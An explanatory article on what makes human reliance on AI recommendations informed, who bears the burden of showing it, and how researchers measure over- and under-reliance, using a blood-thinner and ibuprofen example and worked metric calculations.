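# Informed reliance on AI recommendations: how it is judged and who must show it

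## What reliance on AI advice is, and what a burden of showing is

A person's reliance on an AI recommendation is informed when they understand enough about the system, the decision and their own abilities to decide whether to follow the advice. A recommendation is any output of an AI system that indicates what a person should believe or do in a decision they still make. Examples include a chatbot's answer to a question about a medicine, a mark on a scan that a radiologist then reads, and a credit score that a loan officer then weighs. Two older bodies of work are relevant: decades of research by psychologists and engineers on why pilots and plant operators follow automated systems too readily or too little, and the rules lawyers have worked out on who must prove what when a decision ends badly.

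People now commonly turn to AI for advice. In the past year, 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information, according to *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reported on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults that June. It found that people use chatbots to diagnose themselves and to learn about lab results and treatments, and that nearly all of those who do so find the information helpful. Users' opinion that a chatbot was helpful is a weak guide to whether its advice was right or whether anyone should have acted on it.

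### A question about ibuprofen

A woman takes rivaroxaban, a blood thinner, because she once had a clot in a leg vein. Her back hurts, and she asks a chatbot whether she may take ibuprofen, one of the painkillers called non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs). *Rivaroxaban*, a patient page from the NHS, the British health service, lists some NSAIDs among the medicines that may not mix well with hers, and gives internal bleeding as a serious side effect of rivaroxaban on its own. Danish health records on 51,794 people who took blood thinners after a clot give a rough estimate of how much ibuprofen adds to that risk. According to the European Society of Cardiology's *Risk of internal bleeding doubles when people on anticoagulants take NSAID*, the risk of a bleed was 2.09 times as high while patients were also taking an NSAID, and 1.79 times as high for ibuprofen. These ratios don't show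 how likely a bleed was to begin with. The study's author recommends that patients consult a doctor before combining the two, which is the right advice for her.

In one version of the story, she tells the chatbot that she takes rivaroxaban, and in the other she forgets. If she forgets and the chatbot doesn't ask about other medicines, it may well reply that ibuprofen, at the dose on the packet, is a usual choice for back pain. That answer would be reasonable for most adults who ask, but wrong for her.

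The version in which the person forgets to mention something is realistic. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots could help ordinary people with medical scenarios, and reviewed 30 of the cases by hand. According to Nature Asia's summary (2026), participants often gave the chatbot incomplete or incorrect information, and the chatbots sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information too. The models in that study are now old, and a newer chatbot may ask about other medicines before it answers, but people's habit of leaving things out has probably changed less.

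### Using, trusting, relying, handing over

The woman uses the chatbot as soon as she types her question, but she relies on it only when she acts on the answer, whether by taking the tablet or by leaving it in the box and ringing a pharmacist. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that researchers studying AI advice still cite, treats reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude. It defines trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

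They put a chain of steps from social psychology between trust and reliance. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an act if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust an automated system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone may also have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. At two in the morning, with the pharmacy shut and in bad pain, the woman may doubt the chatbot's yes and take the ibuprofen anyway. Raees and Papangelis therefore argue that measurements of trust do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. A questionnaire about her trust in the chatbot would reveal very little about whether she took the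 ibuprofen or whether she should have.

Handing over a decision goes further than relying on advice. If the woman let a program order her medicines and never looked at the order, she would have no recommendation to weigh. The line is blurry in practice, since a person who accepts every answer unread has kept the decision in name only, and Lee and See describe reliance as a matter of degree. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use "over-reliance" for both accepting a wrong output and delegating a decision that one ought to have kept. They separate both from dependency, a lasting pattern of substituting the system's processing for one's own judgement. Over-reliance happens in a single instance, whereas a person can become dependent without over-relying, even when the system's answers are good.

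### Wrong advice, rejected advice and missing advice

To observe reliance, researchers need to know what a person would have done without the advice. They usually use the judge-advisor system, which psychologists introduced in the 1990s to study advice between people. The judge (the person who decides) first forms a view alone, then sees the advice and makes a final decision. When the advisor is an AI system, researchers compare the first view with the final decision to see what effect the advice had. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a step-by-step procedure of this kind.

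Suppose the woman at first thinks ibuprofen is probably fine because it helped last year. If the chatbot agrees and she takes the tablet, she has in one sense followed its advice, but the advice may have changed nothing. If the chatbot tells her to ask a pharmacist first and she does, it has changed her mind. Outside the laboratory, few people write down what they thought before getting advice, so anyone who later has to work out whether she relied on the chatbot will probably have no record of her first view to compare with what she did.

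Whether following was a good idea depends on the advice. For the version in which she mentions her blood thinner, the possibilities are these:

| | She follows the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice:** "Ask your doctor or pharmacist first" | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Wrong advice:** "Yes, that is fine" | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance is accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. Parasuraman and Riley made this distinction for automation in 1997, calling over-reliance on it "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

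The forgetful version is harder to place in the table. The chatbot's yes is a fair answer to the question she typed but bad advice for the decision she faces. Taking the tablet still counts as over-reliance because the decision is what matters, but that label doesn't establish who was at fault. Alberdi (2009) warned that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about why errors with computer support happen, and can lead them to choose remedies, such as more training, that leave some of the causes unaddressed.

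One much-studied cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid without enough checking. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguished two kinds of error it produces. A commission error is following an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite that information. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. The woman carries a card warning that her medicine puts her at risk of bleeding. If she mentions the rivaroxaban to the chatbot, gets a mistaken yes and takes the tablet without thinking of the card, she makes a commission error. If she forgets to mention it, and doesn't think of the danger because the chatbot says nothing about bleeding, her error is closer to one of omission.

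Skitka measured both in a simulated flight task. Eighty undergraduates tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. About half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was right 94% of the time, and these students knew that it could fail and that their gauges never did. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid recommended a response that the gauges contradicted. Students followed these recommendations 3.92 times on average, and all but one student followed at least one.

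The students underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time, but still followed its wrong directives, so their errors are very unlikely to have come from overrating it. Over all 100 events, the aided group still did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Students in a simulator differ from a patient at home, but a later review, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also concluded that imperfect decision aids lead to both kinds of error. Because the aided group did better overall, showing that someone followed wrong advice on one occasion does not prove that they would have done better to ignore the system.

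### The burden of showing

Suppose the woman takes the ibuprofen and bleeds. Someone may want to know whether she understood what she was relying on, and there may be little evidence. A burden of showing is the duty to produce evidence on a question or lose on that question if the evidence is missing. In court, this is one sense of "burden of proof". Defining the burden in a given setting means specifying who must produce evidence, how much is enough, and who loses if nobody produces any.

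Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, explain that the party with the burden on an issue must produce evidence or lose on that issue. The law separately sets how much evidence is enough, using standards such as "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) or "beyond a reasonable doubt". The standard alone does not determine who loses when there is no evidence, even if a court must be more than 50% sure before it finds for the person who sues.

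Hay and Spier show why this does not follow, and their argument also applies to the chatbot. Suppose the dispute is about whether it warned her, and a log of the conversation would settle the point. She and the company both have the log, know what is in it, and expect the court to find for her if neither produces it. If the chatbot warned her, the company will produce the log. If the company doesn't produce it, the court can infer that there was no warning, whether it requires 51% or 99% certainty. If the burden is on her instead, she will produce the log only if it contains no warning, so her silence counts against her and the company doesn't need to produce anything.

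The inference depends on both sides holding the same evidence, which Hay and Spier assume for simplicity. That assumption is doubtful when the question is what the woman understood, because only she knows whether she had ever heard that painkillers can cause bleeding, or whether she thought of the card. Evidence of how often the chatbot fails to ask about other medicines would be in the developer's test records, if the developer ran such a test.

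The burden also changes with timing. Before a product is released, a developer (the company that builds the system) might have to show a regulator that people on blood thinners who ask about painkillers mostly reach the right decision. The evidence would cover a whole population, including people who forget to mention their medicine, and a developer without it could not release the product. After a harm, the question is about one woman and one conversation. The evidence is the log, her medical records and her own account, and the losing party bears the cost of the injury. Meeting the first burden does not guarantee meeting the second, because a chatbot may serve nearly everyone well in a trial and still leave this woman unaware of the risk she was taking. Hay and Spier note that neither party has to carry a burden in a purely inquisitorial system, where the court gathers the evidence itself.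 A regulator that ran its own tests on chatbots would come close to that.

So far the woman has both made the decision and suffered the harm. Suppose instead that she asks her doctor, who consults an AI system and passes on its mistaken yes. The doctor is the user, meaning the person who receives the recommendation, and the hospital that put the system to use is the deployer. The woman is neither, and she may not even know that a system was involved, but the bleeding happens to her. Ibrahim and colleagues list a doctor following an incorrect AI diagnosis among the short-term harms of over-reliance. In such a case the reliance is the doctor's, so nothing the patient knows can make it informed, and it is much harder to argue that she accepted the risk.

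Two questions about the ibuprofen remain. The first is what the woman would have to understand about the chatbot, her medicine and her own judgement for her reliance to count as informed, both when she mentions the rivaroxaban and when she forgets. The second is whether the woman, the company that built the chatbot, or the organisation that offered it to her has to show that she did or did not understand it.

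## What a user must understand for reliance to be informed

It is not obvious how much a user has to understand for their reliance to count as informed. There are at least five things that one might require of the user:

- They know how the system reaches its advice.
- They know how reliable it is on this kind of question.
- They can check this particular answer.
- They know the stakes and the limits of their own knowledge.
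- They would endorse their reliance if they stopped to reflect on it.

Requiring all five conditions would make informed reliance very rare, since hardly anyone meets them all even when following a doctor's advice. To find out which conditions matter, we can look for people who meet one but are plainly uninformed, or who fail one but are plainly informed.

### Knowing how the system works

An engineer who helped build a chatbot may be able to describe its architecture in detail without knowing how often it overlooks a dangerous combination of medicines. Her knowledge would then be almost no help in deciding whether to follow its advice on painkillers. By contrast, doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and a patient who took it for a headache in 1950 knew enough to take it. Psychiatrists still prescribe lithium without a settled explanation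 of how it steadies mood. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, make a similar point about MRI scanners. Physicians can't fully explain how the scanners work, but they understand them well enough to take responsibility for using them.

Some general knowledge of the system does matter. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes someone who uses a chatbot to draft a literature summary. Relying on it for that is reasonable if the person understands that the chatbot reorganises the text it is given without checking its accuracy or whether papers are missing. Users can know what an answer takes into account without understanding neural networks. The woman who asked about ibuprofen and forgot to mention her blood thinner needed to remember that the chatbot had no information about her beyond her question.

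### The argument that evidence of reliability is enough

Many philosophers and some doctors think that a user with good evidence of reliability has no need of an explanation. The argument has four premises:

1. To be entitled to believe a recommendation, a person needs good reason to think that it is probably right.
2. Evidence that a system is usually right about questions of this kind is such a reason.
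3. People can get that evidence by testing the system, without knowing how it works.
4. An explanation would add too little security to justify what it costs in accuracy.

Aspirin supports the third premise. The fourth is more contentious, and its defenders give two arguments for it. The first is that explanations in medicine are often less reliable than the results they explain. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. The second is that if the most accurate system is also the hardest to explain, insisting on a simpler one means more missed diagnoses. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) report that several authors have called putting interpretability first a possible "lethal prejudice",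 though they themselves reject the charge.

Durán and Jongsma make the other supporting argument. Suppose that a second program explains a skin cancer classifier's verdict by displaying the features of a mole that led to it. The user now has to believe that the display accurately represents what happened inside the classifier, and the second program may be just as opaque as the first, which leaves the user with the same problem. The evidence on how clinicians respond to such displays is not encouraging either. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review of the field, explanations produced after the fact may raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how people present and interpret them.

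Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, list four sources of evidence that a computer simulation is reliable: verification and validation (comparing results with known solutions and with experimental data), robustness analysis (checking whether a result depends on some arbitrary feature of the model), a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. They call this account computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma apply it to an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may trust a dose because a reliable system produced it, and sources like these show that the system is reliable.

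*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), a later statement of the view, defines a person as justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. Read literally, this definition requires nothing of the person. A nurse who has never heard of the dosing system's tests is as justified as the oncologist who studied them. That may be a defensible account of justified belief, but it can't be an account of informed reliance, because the nurse isn't informed. Informed reliance requires the user to have reason to believe that the algorithm is reliable.

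### When a good average does not settle the case

Even if the user has evidence of the system's reliability, the figure she has is an average over many cases, and her question is about one. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) generalizes the objection. A doctor's reliability can be compared with a system's at many levels, and the results may differ. A system might diagnose a condition more reliably than the average doctor, less reliably than the specialist in the room, and less reliably than both for patients over eighty. If the specialist and the system disagree about a patient of eighty-three, the instruction to follow whichever is more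 reliable doesn't determine which comparison to use. Developers also update their systems, so a figure for last spring's version may not hold for today's.

It is harder to judge how far to trust a chatbot, because chatbots answer questions of every kind. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* contrasts them with a program that predicts how long a job will run. The user of that program can compare each prediction with the actual time and adjust their trust. A chatbot's reliability may vary with the content of the question, so a long run of good answers about cooking is poor evidence that it will be right about drug interactions.

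A high score can also measure the wrong thing. Durán discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal" by facial features. It scored 0.954 for area under the curve, which means that, given a random photo from each group, it would rank the two correctly about 95% of the time. Durán treats the score more loosely, as being right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had found some real pattern in the photos. Durán argues that, however accurate the network was, they had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal because of their face.

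The missing theory matters here and not for aspirin, probably because of what the tests measured. Aspirin trials measured pain relief, which is what patients want, whereas the network was tested on how well it matched labels recording whether people in one collection of photos were wanted or convicted. A similar problem arose in a well-known medical case, where a neural network trained on hospital records ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. The ranking accurately forecast deaths under existing care, but would have been dangerous as a guide to whom to send home. A more interpretable model makes such a pattern easier to spot, which is a good reason for developers and hospitals to want one. It is a weaker reason to require every user to understand the model, since spotting the problem took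 medical knowledge.

Advice may also contain value judgements that accuracy figures don't measure. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. To keep the baby safe, some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. The data support both choices. If the system's output were "give antibiotics" instead of "the risk is raised", it would reflect the first group's judgement, and the user might not notice that there had been a choice. Similarly, ranking treatments by how long patients live reflects a value judgement that someone who cares more about avoiding pain would reject.

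Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability justifies a physician in trusting a result, but that the physician needs further reasons before acting on it. Reliance means acting on a recommendation, so their argument doesn't show that evidence of reliability is enough for informed reliance, though it does show that an explanation of how the system works isn't necessary.

### Relying on people who know more

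Most users will never read a validation study and would struggle to judge one. Philosophers had already faced the same difficulty with human experts. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) observed that he believed in relativity physics although he could not follow the mathematics and might never have been able to. He argued that his belief was rational because he had good reasons to believe that other people had good reasons for it. Experts depend on each other in the same way. His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

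Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because a person who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred. If he is right, informed reliance can't generally require being able to check each answer. Checking is still valuable where it is easy, because it can take the place of knowledge about the system. If a chatbot answers that 8,633 is 89 times 97, anyone can confirm this by multiplying, without knowing how often the chatbot is wrong.

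When users can't check the answer, they have to assess the source. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between rival experts: the arguments they give, agreement from other experts, appraisals of them by people who know the field (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because novices can sometimes check them. For example, only an astronomer can predict an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the prediction was right.

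Some items on this list apply to AI systems better than others. Users can't check much of the advice against a clear outcome, as they could a predicted eclipse. Someone on a blood thinner who takes ibuprofen on an AI system's advice and doesn't bleed that week has learned very little about whether the advice was good, since most people in that position wouldn't have bled anyway. Agreement is weak evidence when the sources aren't independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers repeat whatever he believes, and chatbots that learned from much the same text have something of the same problem. On conflicts of interest, he cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for. That is a reason to discount a developer's own figures somewhat. He also warns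 that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of expertise, and chatbots reply that way to almost everything.

For most users, the only practical evidence about an AI system is appraisal by those who know the field, such as a regulator, a hospital that ran its own tests or a pharmacist who uses the product. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) counts institutional practices, such as stress-testing and public and expert debate, as signs of a reliable system. A patient who trusts a scan-reading system because a competent hospital tested it has good reason to believe that the hospital has good reason to trust it, even if she doesn't know its error rate.

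### Whether the system's answer should replace one's own reasons

A user who has good reason to think a system is more reliable than they are may wonder whether to keep thinking about the question at all. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a genuine authority's verdict should pre-empt one's own judgement, and Linda Zagzebski extended his view from action to belief. On her account, a person still has other reasons but does not weigh them against the authority's. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) sets out and rejects their main argument, which is about track records.

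Suppose a user faces 100 yes-or-no questions. She would get 70 right on her own, and the system would get 90 right, with errors independent of hers. They will disagree on about 34 questions, and the system will be right on 27 of those. If she always follows the system, she scores 90. If she gives weight to her own view, and as a result sides with herself in a random half of the disagreements, she scores 80.

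One of Lackey's replies is that a user could get the same score of 90 by treating the system's answer as very strong evidence that always outweighs her own, so the argument doesn't show that she should disregard her own reasons. A more important reply is that following the authority except when one knows it is wrong does better than always following it. In the example, suppose the user can recognise three of the seven questions on which she is right and the system is wrong, perhaps because she knows a fact that she never typed in. If she overrules the system on those three and follows it otherwise, she scores 93. If she also overrules it on four questions where it was right, she scores 89, which is worse than if she had always deferred. Whether overruling the system helps therefore depends on her discrimination, meaning her ability to tell right advice from wrong.

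Zagzebski allows that an outrageous instruction, such as a physician telling a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, can defeat the patient's belief that the physician is an authority. Lackey also objects that recognising the instruction as outrageous already involves weighing evidence, since the patient must compare it with what they already know. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025), an overview of the dispute, shows that it continues.

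Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the debate to AI and reaches a position close to Lackey's. He argues that users should defer by default to a system that has shown itself superior in its domain. They should withhold or reconsider deference when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when they have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. The woman's rivaroxaban prescription is a reason of this last kind if she hasn't mentioned it. Lange thinks that few current systems will easily qualify for default deference, though some narrow medical imaging systems come close. The default may therefore apply less often than users suppose, but the four exceptions still describe what users of weaker systems have to watch for.

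### Stakes and reflection

A user who knows that a medicine checker is wrong once in a hundred times still can't decide sensibly whether to rely on it if she believes that a mistake means an upset stomach when it could mean a serious bleed. The same error rate would be fine for film recommendations, where she needs to know almost nothing. But *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites research by Kapania and colleagues, who found that users in India often treat AI judgements as correct and safe regardless of the stakes. Users also need to know the limits of their own knowledge. The calculation above depended on the user's own score of 70 as well as the system's 90, and a user who imagined that she would score 95 alone would overrule the system far too often.

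Zagzebski (2017) defends endorsement on reflection. *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* describes conscientious self-reflection as central to her theory, on which I can be justified in adopting an authority's belief if I judge conscientiously that following the authority will give me beliefs that survive my own reflection. Lackey objects that someone raised among white supremacists may reflect as carefully as they can and still endorse the group's teachings, because the group supplied the beliefs they reflect with. A user who asks a chatbot whether chatbots are trustworthy, and is satisfied with the reply, has a milder form of the same problem. So endorsement isn't sufficient for informed reliance, and it doesn't seem necessary either. A junior doctor whose hospital requires staff to follow a triage system may know its error rate, its blind spots and the stakes, and think the policy is bad.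 Her reliance is informed, even though she would stop using the system if she could.

### How far informed consent is a model

Medicine already has a standard for informed decisions. A patient's consent to an operation is valid, roughly, if the doctor disclosed the important facts, the patient understood them and had the capacity to decide, and the choice was voluntary. Not all of this standard carries over to AI advice, because consent permits someone else to act. A surgeon who operates without it wrongs the patient, however well the operation goes. A woman who takes a tablet on a chatbot's advice is using the advice to guide her own act and has given nobody permission to do anything.

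Understanding and capacity carry over from consent with little change, since both concern whether a person can use information to decide. Disclosure carries over less well. Consent requires that the surgeon told the patient, because the surgeon owed it to her. A user relying on AI must also know the relevant information, but it doesn't matter whether she learned it from the developer, a newspaper or her pharmacist. A developer that failed to warn her may have done wrong, and that may affect who must show that her reliance was informed, but she is still informed if she learned the same information elsewhere. As for voluntariness, the junior doctor's case suggests that pressure affects how much we should blame a person for relying much more than it affects whether they understood.

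Consent and reliance also differ when someone waives the details. A patient who tells the surgeon to skip them and operate has arguably still given permission, but a user who skips them has gained no reason to follow the advice. Consent also covers one described operation, while a user may tick a box once and then rely on a chatbot a thousand times. The ticked box is no evidence of what they understood about a question they asked eight months later. When a doctor uses an AI system to recommend an operation, the doctor relies on the system and the patient consents to the operation, and each has to understand something different.

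Informing users may not be enough. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) suggest that people may be unable to resist a robot's social cues, such as smiling or holding their gaze, even when they know that there is nothing behind them. They cite experiments in which people followed robots' instructions even when these were obviously mistaken, such as an instruction to pour orange juice over a plant. They think the effect is stronger for physical robots than for agents on a screen, so it is probably weaker for chatbots.

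### Four users

A man asks a chatbot whether he may drive after taking a certain antihistamine. It correctly answers yes, and he drives home. His reliance was appropriate on that occasion because the advice he accepted was right. But he isn't informed, because he would have accepted a no just as readily and doesn't know whether the chatbot is good at such questions. On Durán's definition, his belief could still be justified if the chatbot happens to be reliable, which again suggests that being justified and being informed differ.

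A radiologist with thirty years' experience occasionally overrules a scan-reading system. She is usually right to do so, but she can't tell colleagues what she saw. She would fail any test that required her to state her reasons, although she has exactly the discrimination that the arithmetic above rewards. Her reliance is informed if she has learned from feedback how far she can trust her hunches. Without feedback, she might be just as confident but no better than chance. Lackey would add a restriction. She argues that an oncologist shouldn't tell a patient he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague said so, even if the oncologist knows it to be true, because an expert should be able to answer questions about their judgement. The radiologist's skill may therefore be enough for making her own decision but not for explaining it to the patient.

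If a user scrolls past a notice that the system doesn't know which other medicines they take, and couldn't repeat it ten minutes later, their reliance is uninformed even though the developer disclosed the limitation. A harder case is a user who could repeat the warning but never connects it with the question they are asking. The students in Skitka's flight simulator study knew that their automated aid could fail, yet followed most of its wrong directives. Knowledge that plays no part in the decision seems not to be enough for informed reliance, though it is difficult to tell from outside whether it played a part.

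The last user always follows a system for judging skin lesions. She knows it is wrong 5% of the time and believes, on good evidence, that her own doctor is wrong 12% of the time. Hardwig calls the ideal of thinking for oneself romantic and unrealistic, and he seems to be right in this case, though someone who equates being informed with that ideal will find her lazy. She is as well informed as any user needs to be if she knows what a missed melanoma would mean and would stop following the system if it had never been tried on skin like hers. If nothing would make her stop, she knows only the system's average error rate and is assuming that her case is typical.

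### The smallest set that survives

Three conditions seem to be enough, provided that the user has this understanding in usable form when they decide, whether or not they could put it into words:

- They have good reason to think that following the advice will serve them better than what they would otherwise do. The reason may come from test results, from a competent body that vouches for the system, or from checking the answer.
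- They can recognise common signs that this reason doesn't apply to their case, including that the system lacks a fact that matters.
- They know roughly what happens if the advice is wrong, and whether it settles a choice between values that they might make differently.

For reliance to be informed, users no longer have to know how the system works or endorse their reliance after reflecting on it. They need good reason to rely on the system, and checking its recommendations is one of several ways to have that. They also need to know enough about their own limits to judge whether they would do better alone.

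Zagzebski would restore the requirement to reflect, and would object to a user who keeps weighing exceptions after accepting an authority. Lackey thinks that expert advice is always evidence to weigh with the rest, so she would ask users to do more than watch for exceptions. Hatherley and colleagues might reply that without some interpretability, users will often miss the signs that a case is unusual. That objection is serious for clinicians but weaker for patients, who could seldom use the explanation.

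Hardwig's work suggests the most difficult objection. He held that only experts can judge whether a layperson's doubt about expert advice is sound. If so, users may need the knowledge they came for in order to recognise that a system lacks an important fact. The woman who left out her blood thinner could know that the chatbot sees only what she types and still not know that she should mention it. One can reply that the condition covers only common signs, and that a patient who carries a warning card about bleeding has had the chance to learn this one. But that makes the standard depend on what others have told her. If nobody had mentioned a danger to her, she could meet the standard only if the chatbot asked.

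## How researchers measure whether reliance is appropriate

Researchers can't see what a person understands, so they mostly measure what the person does. They check whether the person's reliance was appropriate, but usually not whether the person knew why it was. They have about a dozen measures for this, and the same person's reliance can count as appropriate under some and inappropriate under others.

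In an invented example, a trainee pharmacist decides whether each of 100 difficult prescriptions is safe to dispense, yes or no. She writes down her own answer, sees an AI system's recommendation, and then gives a final answer. Her first answers are right in 60 cases and the system's recommendations in 80. Both are right in 48 cases and both are wrong in 8. They disagree in the other 44, of which the system is right in 32 and she is right in 12. She never changes an answer that the system agrees with. When they disagree, she adopts the system's answer in 24 of the 32 cases where it is right, and keeps her own in 6 of the 12 where she is right. Her final answers are therefore right in 48 + 24 + 6 = 78 cases.

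### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The crudest measure is the agreement fraction:

agreement fraction = final decisions that match the recommendation ÷ all decisions

The trainee's final decisions matched the AI's recommendations in 86 of 100 cases. But she had already made 56 of those matching decisions before she saw the recommendations, so her agreement rate would have been 56% without them. Some studies still report agreement rates.

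The switch fraction leaves out the cases where the two agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how people's inflated view of their own competence affects reliance, gives it as:

switch fraction = decisions switched to agree with the system ÷ decisions with initial disagreement

The trainee switched to the system's recommendation in 30 of 44 disagreements, or 68%. This is a fair measure of how much she relies on the system, but it counts the 24 switches that helped her the same as the 6 that hurt her. *Knowing About Knowing* therefore also reports accuracy with initial disagreement, the share of those 44 cases that she finally gets right. This is also 30 out of 44, made up of 24 helpful switches and 6 correct refusals. The two measures match here only because she made as many correct refusals as harmful switches.

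Neither fraction suits estimates, where a person can move part of the way towards the advice. For these, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the trainee expects a patient to need a drug for 4 days, the system recommends 8, and she settles on 7. The weight is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review inverts this formula, which would give 1.33.) A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. Neither is good or bad in itself. If the patient turns out to need 5 days, she was right to raise her estimate but raised it too much.

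### Eight combinations and three ways to label them

Researchers need the correct answer to judge whether reliance was appropriate. The person's first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three views on how to label them. Under the "traditional" view, the label depends only on the advice and the final answer. Under the "appropriateness" view, it also depends on the first answer, and cases where that answer matched the advice are ignored. Under the "dominance" view, it depends on whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. The last column of the table counts the trainee's cases.

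| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | Trainee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 24 |
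| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | No label | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | No label | Beneficial reliance | 48 |

The labels differ most in the fourth row, where a person replaces a wrong answer with the system's correct one. This counts as appropriate reliance under the traditional view but as "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view.

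Researchers who agree on what counts as over-reliance may still divide the number of cases by different totals. On the traditional view, the trainee over-relied in 14 of the 20 cases where the advice was wrong. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix counts only the right answers she changed to wrong ones and divides by all 44 disagreements. Another option is to divide that count by the 12 disagreements in which the advice was wrong.

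| Share of | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong, or all right, recommendations | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All disagreements | 6 of 44 (14%) | 8 of 44 (18%) |
| Disagreements where the advice was wrong, or right | 6 of 12 (50%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |

On two of the three, her main error is over-reliance, and on the other it is under-reliance. Saying that users "over-relied in 14% of cases" is nearly meaningless without the denominator.

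### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The bottom row of that table is the mirror image of a pair of measures from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They score people separately on taking good advice and on resisting bad advice:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers changed to the system's right answer ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

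relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

The trainee's RAIR is 24 ÷ 32 = 0.75 and her RSR is 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5. A perfect user would score 1 on both, though Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will, because some of a system's errors are random and have no pattern to learn.

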